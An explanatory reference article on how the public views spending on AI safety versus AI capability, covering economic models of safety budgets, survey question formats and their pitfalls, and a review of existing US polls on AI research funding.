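# Public attitudes toward spending on AI safety compared with AI capability

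## What counts as spending on AI safety and on AI capability

Public attitudes toward spending on artificial intelligence (AI) safety compared with AI capability are ordinary people's views on how much money should go toward making AI systems less dangerous and how much toward making them able to do more. Researchers learn about these views mostly from surveys, which record stated preferences, meaning what people say they want rather than what they do or pay for. Polls on AI often ask about topics close to spending rather than spending itself, and the phrase "AI safety" covers anything from filtering rude chatbot replies to preventing human extinction. Measuring these preferences, or judging a claim about them, requires defining both kinds of spending first.

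Safety spending is money, computing power or staff time meant mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems. In interpretability research, for example, scientists try to work out what goes on inside a model, because even its developers cannot directly see why it gave an answer. Safety spending also includes testing a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. Capability spending is money, computing power or staff time meant mainly to make AI systems able to do more. It includes training larger models on more chips and searching for training methods that produce more capable models with the same chips.

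Plenty of work serves both purposes. For example, companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the chatbots less likely to produce abusive or dangerous text, and also better at following instructions, which customers pay for. Because the definitions use the word "mainly", how such work is classified depends on the developer's intention, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account of it.

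### Who spends, and how much

AI companies, governments and philanthropists all pay for this work. Governments fund university research and run testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and philanthropists fund researchers at universities and non-profit groups. Of the three, the companies have budgets that show safety and capability spending together, and the most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

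Anthropic's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train its models and run the service it sells. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). At most 27 percent of that went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is the closest thing to a capability budget in the accounts, but it includes an unspecified amount for safety research.

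Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week of July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Applying 6 percent to the $5.93 billion gives roughly $360 million for the half-year. This estimate is crude because it extends one week to six months, its base includes compute that staff used for everyday work, and it leaves out salaries. Anthropic also counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so counting some of it as safety would have given a higher share.

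Less is known about spending outside Anthropic. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, but a count of papers is a poor measure of spending. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Those shares include some safety work, which can't be separated out. Governments and philanthropists also fund safety work and define it in their own ways, so any worldwide total for safety spending has a wide margin of error. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy, listing the allocation of compute among the things the public should be able to track.

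Headline figures for investment in data centres can overstate spending on capability, because the same chips that train a model can later answer customers' questions. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of future chip capacity. Outsiders can't tell how much of that capacity will make models more capable and how much will serve existing users.

### Customers as the third claimant

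Extra dollars for AI safety don't have to come out of spending on capability, though poll questions that set one against the other imply that they do. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) starts from a lab that divides its chips among three uses: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If a regulator wants more safety research, the chips can come from customers or from capability research, and Gan asks which source is cheaper.

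His scenario covers an 18-month "takeoff" in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, and the danger of losing control of the AI grows as the AI becomes more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down all later danger. The regulator tries to minimize the danger while limiting both the loss of service to customers and the delay to each advance.

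If the compute for safety comes from customers, capability research continues at full speed and new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their chips but progress slows. Each percentage point of compute taken from research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, a little over three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous stage, so a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips they will get back once capability research has finished. How much the wait for chips hurts them depends on whether they can use those chips.

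| Who gives up the compute | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.33 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 4.10 | 66.13 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 4.10 | 37.05 | 0.111 |

The figures are in the units of Gan's model, per unit of compute share moved into safety. Taking compute from customers loses less in one case, and taking it from capability research loses less in the other. The losses are equal when customers end up with 63.5 percent of the chips after the takeoff. Above that share, the extra safety compute should come from customers, and below it, some should come from capability research as well. Timing also matters a great deal. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service during the takeoff, and the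 lab uses most of the extra safety compute early, the probability of catastrophe in the scenario falls from 75 to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well would lower it by less than one more percentage point.

None of these probabilities is an estimate. Gan takes the 75 percent, and much else, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also runs the model at 25 percent, where early safety work reduces the risk to 14 percent and the break-even point stays the same. The break-even point changes far more when he varies how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. It falls to 36.5 percent if each extra unit of service is worth as much as the last, and rises to 239.9 percent if the value falls faster than in his baseline. Anything above 100 percent means that capability research should always be worthwhile. Gan says this setting is a choice about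 how to value services, and a larger sacrifice from customers also shifts the result toward capability research.

He does offer a verdict on a real company, Anthropic. In his model, capability research should pay once it takes more than 64 percent of compute, whatever customers can use. Anthropic's accounts put at least 73 percent of its compute spending outside paying customers, but that share includes people who use Claude for free. Without them, Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use come to 66 percent or more. That figure is close to the threshold and still includes internal use, so the verdict may be right, but only by a thin margin.

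For pollsters, the useful part of Gan's model is its set-up. Many respondents are customers of AI companies, so a question that offers only "safety" and "capability" may leave out what they would give up, such as a faster chatbot or a higher limit on its use. The model contains no prices, so it can't be used to estimate that loss in dollars. When a government pays, the money may come from taxes or from another programme, and then the trade-off is between AI safety and, say, hospitals. Someone could coherently want more spending on both safety and capability.

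### Yardsticks for a public answer

If a survey found that people want 20 percent of AI budgets to go to safety, that would be more than three times the share of research compute that Anthropic reported for its sample week, but well below what a group of prominent scientists has asked for. In a May 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budget toward "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

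The proposed third covers more than safety, although people often quote it as a third for safety. The listed research areas include detecting dangerous abilities and keeping AI systems honest, but also reducing bias and building in the values of the many populations that AI will affect. A lab that counts only its risk research as safety would therefore report a smaller share than if it also counted its fairness work. The scientists described the third as comparable to what the same funders spend on capabilities, so they evidently assumed that a good part of the budget goes to neither. The fraction reflects their judgement that safety research lags far behind, rather than a calculation.

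In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. Because the pledge excluded compute secured later, the company could honour it with a shrinking fraction of its total compute if it kept buying chips.

Economists ask what a reduction in risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) begins with the roughly $10 million at which United States agencies value a life when they decide on safety rules. If AI carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than average annual output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output. Jones therefore claims that spending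 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) every year could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". His calculation puts no value on future generations, and including them would raise the figure.

Jones assumes that the 1 percent risk is real and arrives once, within a decade or two. He calls that figure conservative, since AI researchers in a large survey gave median answers of 5 or 10 percent. He also assumes that spending can lower the risk, which is the weaker assumption. His simplest formula multiplies the 1 percent risk, the value of a remaining life (about 180 times a year's consumption), and a factor for how strongly risk responds to spending. He sets that factor at 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The product is 1.8 percent of GDP. In his fuller model, he supposes that half of the risk is removable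 and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending then rises to 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

Neither guess about effectiveness is based on data, so Jones runs the model ten million times with randomly drawn values. The optimal amount of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in 33 percent of the runs, because the risk is small and spending barely reduces it. It would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, with everything else at his baseline. Bengio and colleagues, who want far more spending, concede that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the main problems in time. Jones's opening comparison with the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic doesn't support his estimate either, because he grants that the pandemic was short and that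 few people think 4 percent was the right amount.

Jones shows what a person ought to pay if they accept his premises. Whether people would agree to pay that much in a survey is a separate question, which economists study by asking about willingness to pay. His 5 percent comes to about $4,250 a year for each American. A respondent who refuses to pay that may doubt the risk, doubt that the money would help, or be unable to afford it.

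### Rules, pace and money

Support for AI safety can mean support for rules, a slower pace or funding, and a poll usually measures only one of these. Bengio and colleagues ask for all three in the same article. Their proposed rules would have governments license the most capable systems and give outside auditors access to them. On pace, they want governments to be ready to halt development when a system shows worrying abilities. Their funding proposal is the one-third share for safety.

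People can support AI safety measures without supporting spending on safety. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models and let independent auditors check their controls. As Gan points out, it sets aside no compute for safety research, so a voter could welcome the accord without having agreed to any safety spending. Support for slowing AI development is also different from support for funding safety research. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what a planner acting for all of humanity would choose. They conclude that where the risk of extinction cannot be brought to zero, the planner may prefer never to build the most powerful AI. They also find that the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk, but a ban and a research budget are different policies, and a person might back the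 ban because it looks cheaper.

Suppose 70 percent of respondents tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down. Some may want the freed chips to go to safety research, which is Gan's second source of funding. Others may want the chips to go to customers, or want the companies to buy fewer chips in the first place. The pollster cannot distinguish these groups without asking how the companies should spend the money.

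## Choosing a question that makes people divide money

Pollsters can use six standard kinds of question to ask the public how AI companies should spend their money. The questions differ mainly in how much of the trade-off respondents have to face. *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment* (Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) describes a difficulty that affects all six, because budgets are complicated and most people follow the details of public policy only loosely. A question that leaves out the costs gets easy answers that mean little, while one that includes every cost may be too hard to answer.

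### Too much, too little or about right

A pollster can ask, "Are AI companies spending too much, too little or about the right amount on making AI systems safe?" and then ask the same about making AI systems able to do more. People can answer quickly, and their answers are easy to compare from year to year. The answers show relative preferences, meaning whether people want companies to spend more, less or the same compared with what they think companies spend now.

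Most people have no basis for judging whether safety should get a larger or smaller share of the money than it does now. Just Capital (2025), a nonprofit that polls Americans about corporate behaviour, noted that the top AI developers had not disclosed what they spend on safety. Anthropic has since reported a share for one sample week, but few respondents will have seen it. Two people who both want 20 percent of the money to go to safety will give opposite answers if one thinks the present share is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 40 percent. The pollster can detect this difference by also asking each person to guess the present share.

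The format also lets people ask for more of everything. Mark Robbins and Bill Simonsen, who study local government, have criticized city budget surveys for this. In a passage quoted in American City & County's *When budget surveys fall short*, they write that without real constraints, citizens seem to accept "any government services that don't offend them". Barnes and colleagues don't blame the respondents, since wanting both more spending and lower taxes is consistent when nobody has said you can't have both. But a respondent who answers "too little" about both safety and capability hasn't told the pollster which matters more to them.

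### Support or oppose a named sum

A survey question can name a specific sum, such as "Would you support or oppose the federal government spending an extra $2 billion a year on research to make AI systems safe?" A yes means the person accepts that sum for that purpose, at least when nobody mentions what the spending would replace. But few people can judge whether $2 billion is a lot. It comes to about $6 per American, and the same programme looks much smaller when the question gives that figure instead.

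A split-ballot experiment, which gives different wordings to random parts of the sample, can show whether the amount affects support. One third might read $200 million, another third $2 billion and the rest $20 billion. If support is about the same in all three groups, people are reacting to the phrase "make AI systems safe", and the poll is not evidence for a particular budget. The label given to the spending can also change support a great deal, as the word "welfare" does in American spending polls.

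Questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) come close to this format but name no sum. The institute, a research and polling group, told 1,228 Americans that the federal standards agency responsible for AI was short of funding, then asked about a foundation that could raise private and philanthropic money for it. Forty-three percent supported the foundation, 18 percent opposed it and 39 percent weren't sure. In the same survey, 56 percent supported giving the agency's AI Safety Institute a firm basis in law, after reading a long account of its mission. Support was 47 percent for a bill that would do this and also fund testing facilities, prizes for AI breakthroughs and shared datasets. The nine-point drop may be because some of those additions would advance capability, but it may also be because the second question described the Safety Institute's mission much more briefly.

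### Forced choice

A forced choice makes respondents pick one of two options: "Should AI companies put more of their research money into making AI systems safe, or into making them able to do more?" Respondents cannot ask for more of both. The result is also easy to report, which is partly why so many AI polls use the format.

Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed and 11 percent were unsure. The trade-off was between safety rules and speed, so the 80 percent doesn't measure views on how to divide money.

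The option people prefer can also depend on the alternative offered. In its January 2025 survey, the AI Policy Institute compared three approaches to regulation, two at a time: a temporary ban on building larger AI systems, mandatory safety measures, and no regulation of developers.

| Pair offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |
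| Ban or safety mandates | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% |

Campaigners could quote the first row as strong support for a ban, or the second as a rejection of one. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that the public would rather ban AI development than leave it unregulated, which is accurate but covers only one of the three pairs. Safety mandates beat both alternatives, and when the institute repeated the exercise with likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory standards again beat every alternative. A preference that holds against several alternatives deserves more trust, so a question on money could compare safety spending with capability spending, then with lower prices for customers, and then with lower taxes.

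Even a sound forced choice doesn't show how people would divide the money. Someone who would give safety 51 percent and someone who would give it 95 percent both pick safety. A forced choice also doesn't separate strong views from weak ones. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned Americans to three survey instruments to learn how well each separates opinions that affect a person's behaviour from opinions that don't. The simplest precaution is to also ask respondents how much the issue matters to them.

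### Dividing a fixed sum

A budget-allocation question asks the respondent to divide a fixed sum among several purposes: "Imagine that AI companies have $100 to spend on research. How many dollars should go to making AI systems safe, and how many to making them able to do more? Your answers must add up to $100." The answers are numbers, and respondents can see that each dollar they give to one purpose leaves a dollar less for the other.

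People can divide a budget among competing uses, though with some difficulty. Soguel, Caperchione and Cohen, in *Allocating government budgets according to citizen preferences*, asked 428 people in Greece, Italy and Switzerland to divide 100 units among ten functions of government according to how useful they found each one. Nobody gave all 100 units to one function, and education and health came out clearly ahead of defence and culture. But 57 percent of the amounts were 5, 10 or 15. The researchers concluded that respondents rounded their answers but did not simply anchor on the 10 units that an even split would give each function.

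That conclusion looks a little generous given the real budgets. The three governments spent an average of 39.8 percent of their budgets on social protection and 0.7 percent on housing and community amenities. Respondents gave the two functions an average of 12.2 and 8.2 units. All ten averages fell between 6.3 and 16.3, close to an equal split even where actual spending is far from equal. Respondents may disagree with their governments. They may also have started from 10 units for each function and adjusted, and the data can't rule this out. They were mostly public servants, managers and students on courses in subjects such as economics and public administration, and they answered with a researcher in the room, so a general sample would probably round more.

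If people divide $100 between only two purposes, many will put $50 on each because it sounds fair or because they have no view. Adding a third line for serving existing customers, which competes for the same chips in Gan's model, moves the even split to about $33. If the third line lowers the average for safety from the high forties to the low thirties, much of the answer comes from the format. Giving each version to a random half of the sample would show whether this happens.

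People who aren't told the current split may not realize that their $30 for safety is a large increase, but those who are told may anchor on it, meaning that they start from the current figure and move too little. Neither version is neutral, which is a good reason to run both.

The closest published questions on AI come from Just Capital. In its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), 59 percent of the public said that companies should spend more than 5 percent of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety. The figure was the same three months earlier in its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), where the only brackets were zero, up to 5 percent and over 5 percent, so someone who wants 6 percent is grouped with someone who wants 60 percent. The question also covers every company that invests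 in AI, not only the developers, and doesn't mention capability.

Another reason for caution is that when Just Capital asked the same question about support for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 58 percent wanted companies to spend more than 5 percent on it. It seems more likely that "more than 5 percent" sounds like a modest amount for any good cause than that people value the two causes almost equally.

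An earlier wave came closer to making people divide money. For Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), pollsters asked people to divide the profits from AI by percentage among uses that included innovation and research, shareholder returns, lower prices, and safety and security. Those profits come from using AI across the whole economy, so "innovation and research" could include a drug company's research budget, which isn't spending on AI capability. Later waves asked people to pick their top three uses instead, which is easier to answer but doesn't measure how much they would give to each.

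### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most a person says they would pay for something. Economists developed the main survey technique for measuring it, contingent valuation, to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air. The researcher describes a hypothetical improvement and its cost, then asks whether the respondent would pay for it. For AI, the question might read: "A proposed programme would fund safety research that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would raise your household's taxes by $200 a year. Would you vote for it or against it?"

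The researcher randomly varies the $200 price across respondents. Fewer people vote yes as the price rises, and the price at which half vote yes is the median willingness to pay. The mean is harder to estimate because it depends on how many people would pay far more than the highest price in the survey. Testing Jones's calculation of about $4,250 a year for each American would require prices in the thousands of dollars.

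Barnes and colleagues note that respondents tend to overstate their willingness to pay because they never receive the tax bill. Answers can also be too low when people who value safety vote no because they think AI companies should pay for it. A follow-up question about why they voted no can identify those cases.

The most damaging error for AI is that people may ignore the size of the benefit. Suppose half the sample reads that the programme lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the other half reads that it lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. The second reduction is a fifth as large. If both groups would pay $150, that amount measures concern about AI, and dividing it by the reduction in risk would give a meaningless value per unit of safety.

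People may also be paying for the method as much as for the safety. In *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of Swedes about eight ways of protecting vulnerable road users, to see how willingness to pay varied with the measure and with whether it was presented as a public or a private good. A survey on AI could also vary the method, asking one group about more testing by a government institute and another about research inside AI companies.

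Contingent valuation can also ask what compensation people would accept to give something up, which suits the customers in Gan's model. A pollster could ask chatbot subscribers how much lower the monthly price would have to be for them to accept a year's delay in the next version. The answers would put a price on slower capability progress, which a tax question about safety does not measure.

### Conjoint experiments

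In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature. An AI version might show each respondent several pairs like this one:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI systems safe | $3 billion a year | $1 billion a year |
| Research to make AI systems able to do more | $2 billion a year | $6 billion a year |
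| Extra tax per household | $80 a year | $20 a year |
| Who does the work | Government laboratories | AI companies |

Researchers then compare how often proposals with $3 billion for safety win and how often proposals with $1 billion do, averaging over all other features. They can also measure the value of one feature in terms of another. If an extra $1 billion for safety raised a proposal's chance of winning by four points, and an extra $10 of tax lowered it by two, respondents would on average accept $20 more in tax for the extra billion. Because several features change at once, people feel less pressure to give the respectable answer on any one.

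A standard conjoint experiment draws every feature separately, so it will produce impossible budgets, such as a Proposal A that spends $5 billion and costs each household $80 alongside a Proposal B that spends $7 billion and costs $20. If the researcher makes the numbers add up, the features are no longer independent, because the total and the safety figure determine the capability figure. Barnes and colleagues explain that the usual analysis then breaks down, since it depends on changing one feature while the others stay the same.

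One study of the British budget showed respondents the current spending on fifteen items, then a proposal that changed three of them and, in two thirds of cases, the overall level of tax. The changes in each proposal cancelled out exactly. Each person made five such comparisons, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate people's preferred budgets from these choices. On average, respondents wanted 19 percent more for housing and utilities, 15 percent more for health and 55 percent less for overseas aid, and they would accept higher taxes overall. When the researchers used only the proposals that left tax alone, the preferred budget was about the current size, with similar priorities within it. Including the tax option therefore affects the estimate of preferred total spending far more than the estimate of how people want to divide it.

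They also found that respondents judged changes in percentages rather than in pounds. A proposal to triple a small AI safety budget may therefore seem drastic, even when it costs less than a 1 percent rise in a large budget.

To check their estimate of the ideal budget, the researchers asked a new sample to choose between it and the current budget. More people chose the estimated ideal, though by a smaller margin than the model had predicted. Political scientists have already run conjoint experiments on AI, including Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered seven countries, and Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology*. Those experiments were about how governments should regulate AI, so a budget version has yet to be done.

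### People without a view

All six formats depend on respondents having a preference to report. On an unfamiliar subject, many will instead make up an answer on the spot, which is known as a non-attitude. The research group Rethink Priorities raised this problem after polling 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It wrote that AI risk was complicated and probably new to most of them, and that more work was needed to be sure that such questions captured real attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions".

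Rethink Priorities' own results gave grounds for the worry. Forty-eight percent of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9 percent in a Monmouth University poll earlier that year. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities offered more gradations between good and harm, but its researchers couldn't say for certain what caused the gap. Support for a pause in AI research varied less, at 51 percent against 58 to 61 percent in a YouGov poll with different wordings. A different description of AI can reasonably lead to a different answer, so a shift between wordings doesn't prove that people lack opinions. But a gap of 39 points suggests that many of them had no firm opinion.

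The easiest check is to offer a "don't know" option. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey, 20 percent of respondents were "not sure" when choosing between safety mandates and no regulation, and 39 percent were "not sure" about the foundation to fund the standards agency. The foundation question was the closest to money and had the highest share of "not sure" answers. Pollsters also need to report these answers separately. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) counts people who choose "not sure" separately from those who skip the question. If a pollster leaves the option out or drops those answers before calculating percentages, the published figures don't show how many people guessed or abstained.

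Knowledge questions also help. Pew Research Center asks whether people have heard a lot, a little or nothing about AI, but people who say they have heard a lot may still know nothing about AI budgets. Asking people to guess what share of spending now goes to safety is a better test here. If those who guess roughly right want much the same split as everyone else, ignorance doesn't explain the result.

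Interviewing the same people again a few weeks later shows how stable their answers are. If 15 percent of respondents switch sides on a forced choice and nobody has really changed their mind, then about 30 percent were guessing, because half of those who guess at random will pick the same side twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions for February to March and June to July, but the totals alone can't show how many people guessed, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

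Open-ended follow-ups can reveal what people meant by an answer. In 2023, 59 percent of Americans agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, 23.4 percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction and 21.6 percent thought it wasn't a threat yet. Some still wanted action on AI and objected only to the comparison with nuclear war. One respondent wanted AI resources "diverted to climate change and social movements". People who answer "oppose" to a spending question could have similarly varied reasons.

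### Who answers, and how precisely

Researchers build a probability panel by inviting people at random, usually from a list of home addresses, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Pew's panel works this way, and Pew has given tablets and data plans to members without home internet. In an opt-in web panel, people sign up themselves, often for small payments. Opt-in panels are cheaper, and many AI polls use them.

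Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers. If people under 30 make up 10 percent of respondents but 20 percent of adults, each of them counts double. Rethink Priorities, which recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific, used a more elaborate version. It estimated the views of each type of person, defined by features such as age, education, income and state, and combined the estimates according to each type's share of the population.

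Weighting makes results less precise because a few respondents count for many. For a random sample of 1,000 and a question that divides people evenly, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. Weighting multiplies the quantity under the square root by a number called the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68 for its February to March wave, so its 1,330 respondents give the same precision as a simple random sample of about 790, and the margin of error is about 3.5 points rather than 2.7. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for the 1,007 likely voters in its June 2026 survey, the same as for a simple random sample of about 540.

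Not every published margin allows for this. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* gives 3.1 points for an opt-in sample, which is the margin for 1,000 randomly chosen people without weighting. The Harris Poll, which interviews the public for Just Capital, reported 2.6 points for 2,052 adults in autumn 2025 and 2.5 points for 1,000 adults in January 2026, although the smaller sample should have the larger margin. Harris calculates these figures from a statistical model rather than from random sampling, so they aren't comparable with the margins of a probability panel.

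Web panels attract people who are comfortable with technology, and about 7 percent of American adults never go online. Weighting by age or education doesn't correct for this bias, and the margin of error doesn't account for it. Rethink Priorities found that less frequent internet users in its sample tended to be more concerned about AI, but adjusting for internet use barely changed its overall estimates.

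Changing who is surveyed can also change the results. Just Capital polled all adults in its first wave, then limited the survey to people who use AI or have some interest in it, which removed about 28 percent of those it contacted in January 2026. Between the two waves, the share who expected AI to be a net benefit to society rose from 58 to 66 percent. If nobody it screened out had expected a net benefit, the January figure for all adults would have been 48 percent. Just Capital warned in the spring that the waves were not strictly comparable, but its next report presented the rise from 58 to 70 percent as the survey's most consistent positive trend.

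### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a pollster asks 1,000 people to divide $100 between safety and capability. A random half also reads that companies now put $6 of every $100 into safety. The pollster wants to know whether this information changes the answers.

She first has to guess how widely the answers will vary. If they were spread evenly from $0 to $100, their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, would be about 29. She assumes 25. The standard error of the difference between the two halves, which measures how much it would vary by chance between such surveys, is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about $1.60. By the usual convention, she can call a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about $3.10. She would still miss a true difference of exactly that size half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a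 true difference, she needs it to be about $4.40, so a gap of $5 is large enough. With a design effect as large as Annenberg's, the standard error would rise to about $2.05, and a measured gap of $5 would still exceed 1.96 standard errors.

In a forced choice with the same two groups, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. The gap between the groups would have to exceed about 6 points to pass the same test, and she would need a true gap of about 9 points for an 80 percent chance of finding it. Here are her 1,000 answers:

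| Dollars for safety | Without the current split | With the current split |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 75 people | 120 people |
| $30 | 100 people | 135 people |
| $50 | 225 people | 145 people |
| $70 | 50 people | 50 people |
| $100 | 50 people | 50 people |
| Mean | $47 | $42 |
| Median | $50 | $30 |

The mean falls by $5, about three standard errors, so the information made a difference. The median, the middle answer when answers are put in order, falls by $20, from $50 to $30. Only 80 more people wrote less than $50, but that brought the number at $30 or below to 255 of the 500. If six of those 255 had written $50, the median would have stayed at $50. When answers cluster on a few round numbers, the median can stay the same through a large change of opinion and then jump because of a handful of people.

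The mean has a different weakness. The 50 people in each group who gave everything to safety account for $10 of their group's mean, and some of them may have been protesting against AI rather than setting a budget. The mean is the budget that would result if every respondent controlled an equal share of the money, while the median is the amount that could win a majority vote against any other, provided that people prefer amounts closer to their own. A newspaper could truthfully report either "the public would spend 42 percent on safety" or "half the public would spend 30 percent or less", so the pollster should publish the whole table.

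A forced choice between safety and capability would have given a third impression. Suppose that people who gave safety more than $50 pick safety, people who gave it less pick capability, and those who gave it exactly $50 split evenly. Safety would then get 42.5 percent of the choices in the first group and 34.5 percent in the second. The 8-point gap passes the test, so she would still have learned that the information matters. But the main finding would be that the public puts capability first, even though the average respondent in both groups wanted safety to get at least seven times the share that the second group read about.

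She still wouldn't know why the second group gave less. Perhaps they saw from the $6 how large an increase $50 would be and reconsidered, or perhaps they anchored on the low number. To find out, she could add a third group that is told instead that $94 of every $100 goes to capability, and is asked for the capability amount first. If that group gives safety noticeably more than the second did, the answers depend on which number people see first.

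## Reading polls on who should pay for AI research

As of early October 2026, no pollster in the United States, Britain or elsewhere appears to have published a survey asking the public to divide a sum between AI safety and AI capability, or even to say which should get more money. The closest are a handful of American polls on public money for AI research, company spending on safety, and support for a government safety body, each of which covers at most one side of the trade-off. The more common polls on rules for AI and the pace of its development, such as Gallup's, don't cover spending.

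### The questions that come closest to money

In 2024 four senators, including the majority leader Chuck Schumer, published a plan that included $32 billion a year for AI research and development. On 26 and 27 June, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked 1,225 likely voters from web panels about the plan. Fairclough reports the results in *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn’t Fund AI Innovation*.

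In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked more general questions. They surveyed 2,519 American adults online for the University of Wisconsin-Madison between 7 and 16 October 2025. Respondents used a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate three statements, which expressed support for research that involves AI, federal funding of that research, and industry funding of it.

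The table adds the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 questions and Just Capital's question on company budgets. Format has its own column because it matters as much as the percentage.

| Poll | Subject | Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairclough, June 2024 | Spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money on AI research and development | Support or oppose a named sum | About 60% oppose |
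| Fairclough, June 2024 | Funding AI research regardless of safety guidelines, or only once they are in place | Forced choice | 73% would wait |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Research that involves AI | Agree or disagree | 61.2% for, 19.5% against |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Federal funding for that research | Agree or disagree | 46.5% for, 32.2% against |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Industry funding for that research | Agree or disagree | 52.1% for, 24.2% against |
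| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | A foundation to raise private money for the federal standards agency | Support or oppose, no sum | 43% for, 18% against |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | A firm legal basis for the US AI Safety Institute | Support or oppose, no sum | 56% for, 12% against |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Slowing China with export controls and security rules, or speeding up America with subsidies and lighter regulation | Forced choice | 45% controls, 25% subsidies |
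| Just Capital, April 2026 | Share of AI investment that companies should spend on safety | Choice of brackets | 59% say over 5% |

Eom and colleagues also break their answers down by party, age and education, but those breakdowns contain mistakes. The party table for AI research has a total of 46.5 percent in favour, which is the figure for federal funding. In their summary, they describe college graduates as more supportive of AI research than other people, at 54.5 percent, but the figure for all respondents is 61.2 percent. The totals in the main table are safer to use. The researchers describe the trends as similar to those in a similar survey they ran in 2022, but they don't give the 2022 percentages for these three statements, so readers can't tell from the new report whether support for funding has risen or fallen.

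### Opposition to the $32 billion

The sum in the Data for Progress question comes to about $94 per American. The pollsters tested no other amount, so the 60 percent who said no may have objected to the size of the bill, to taxpayers paying it, or to AI itself.

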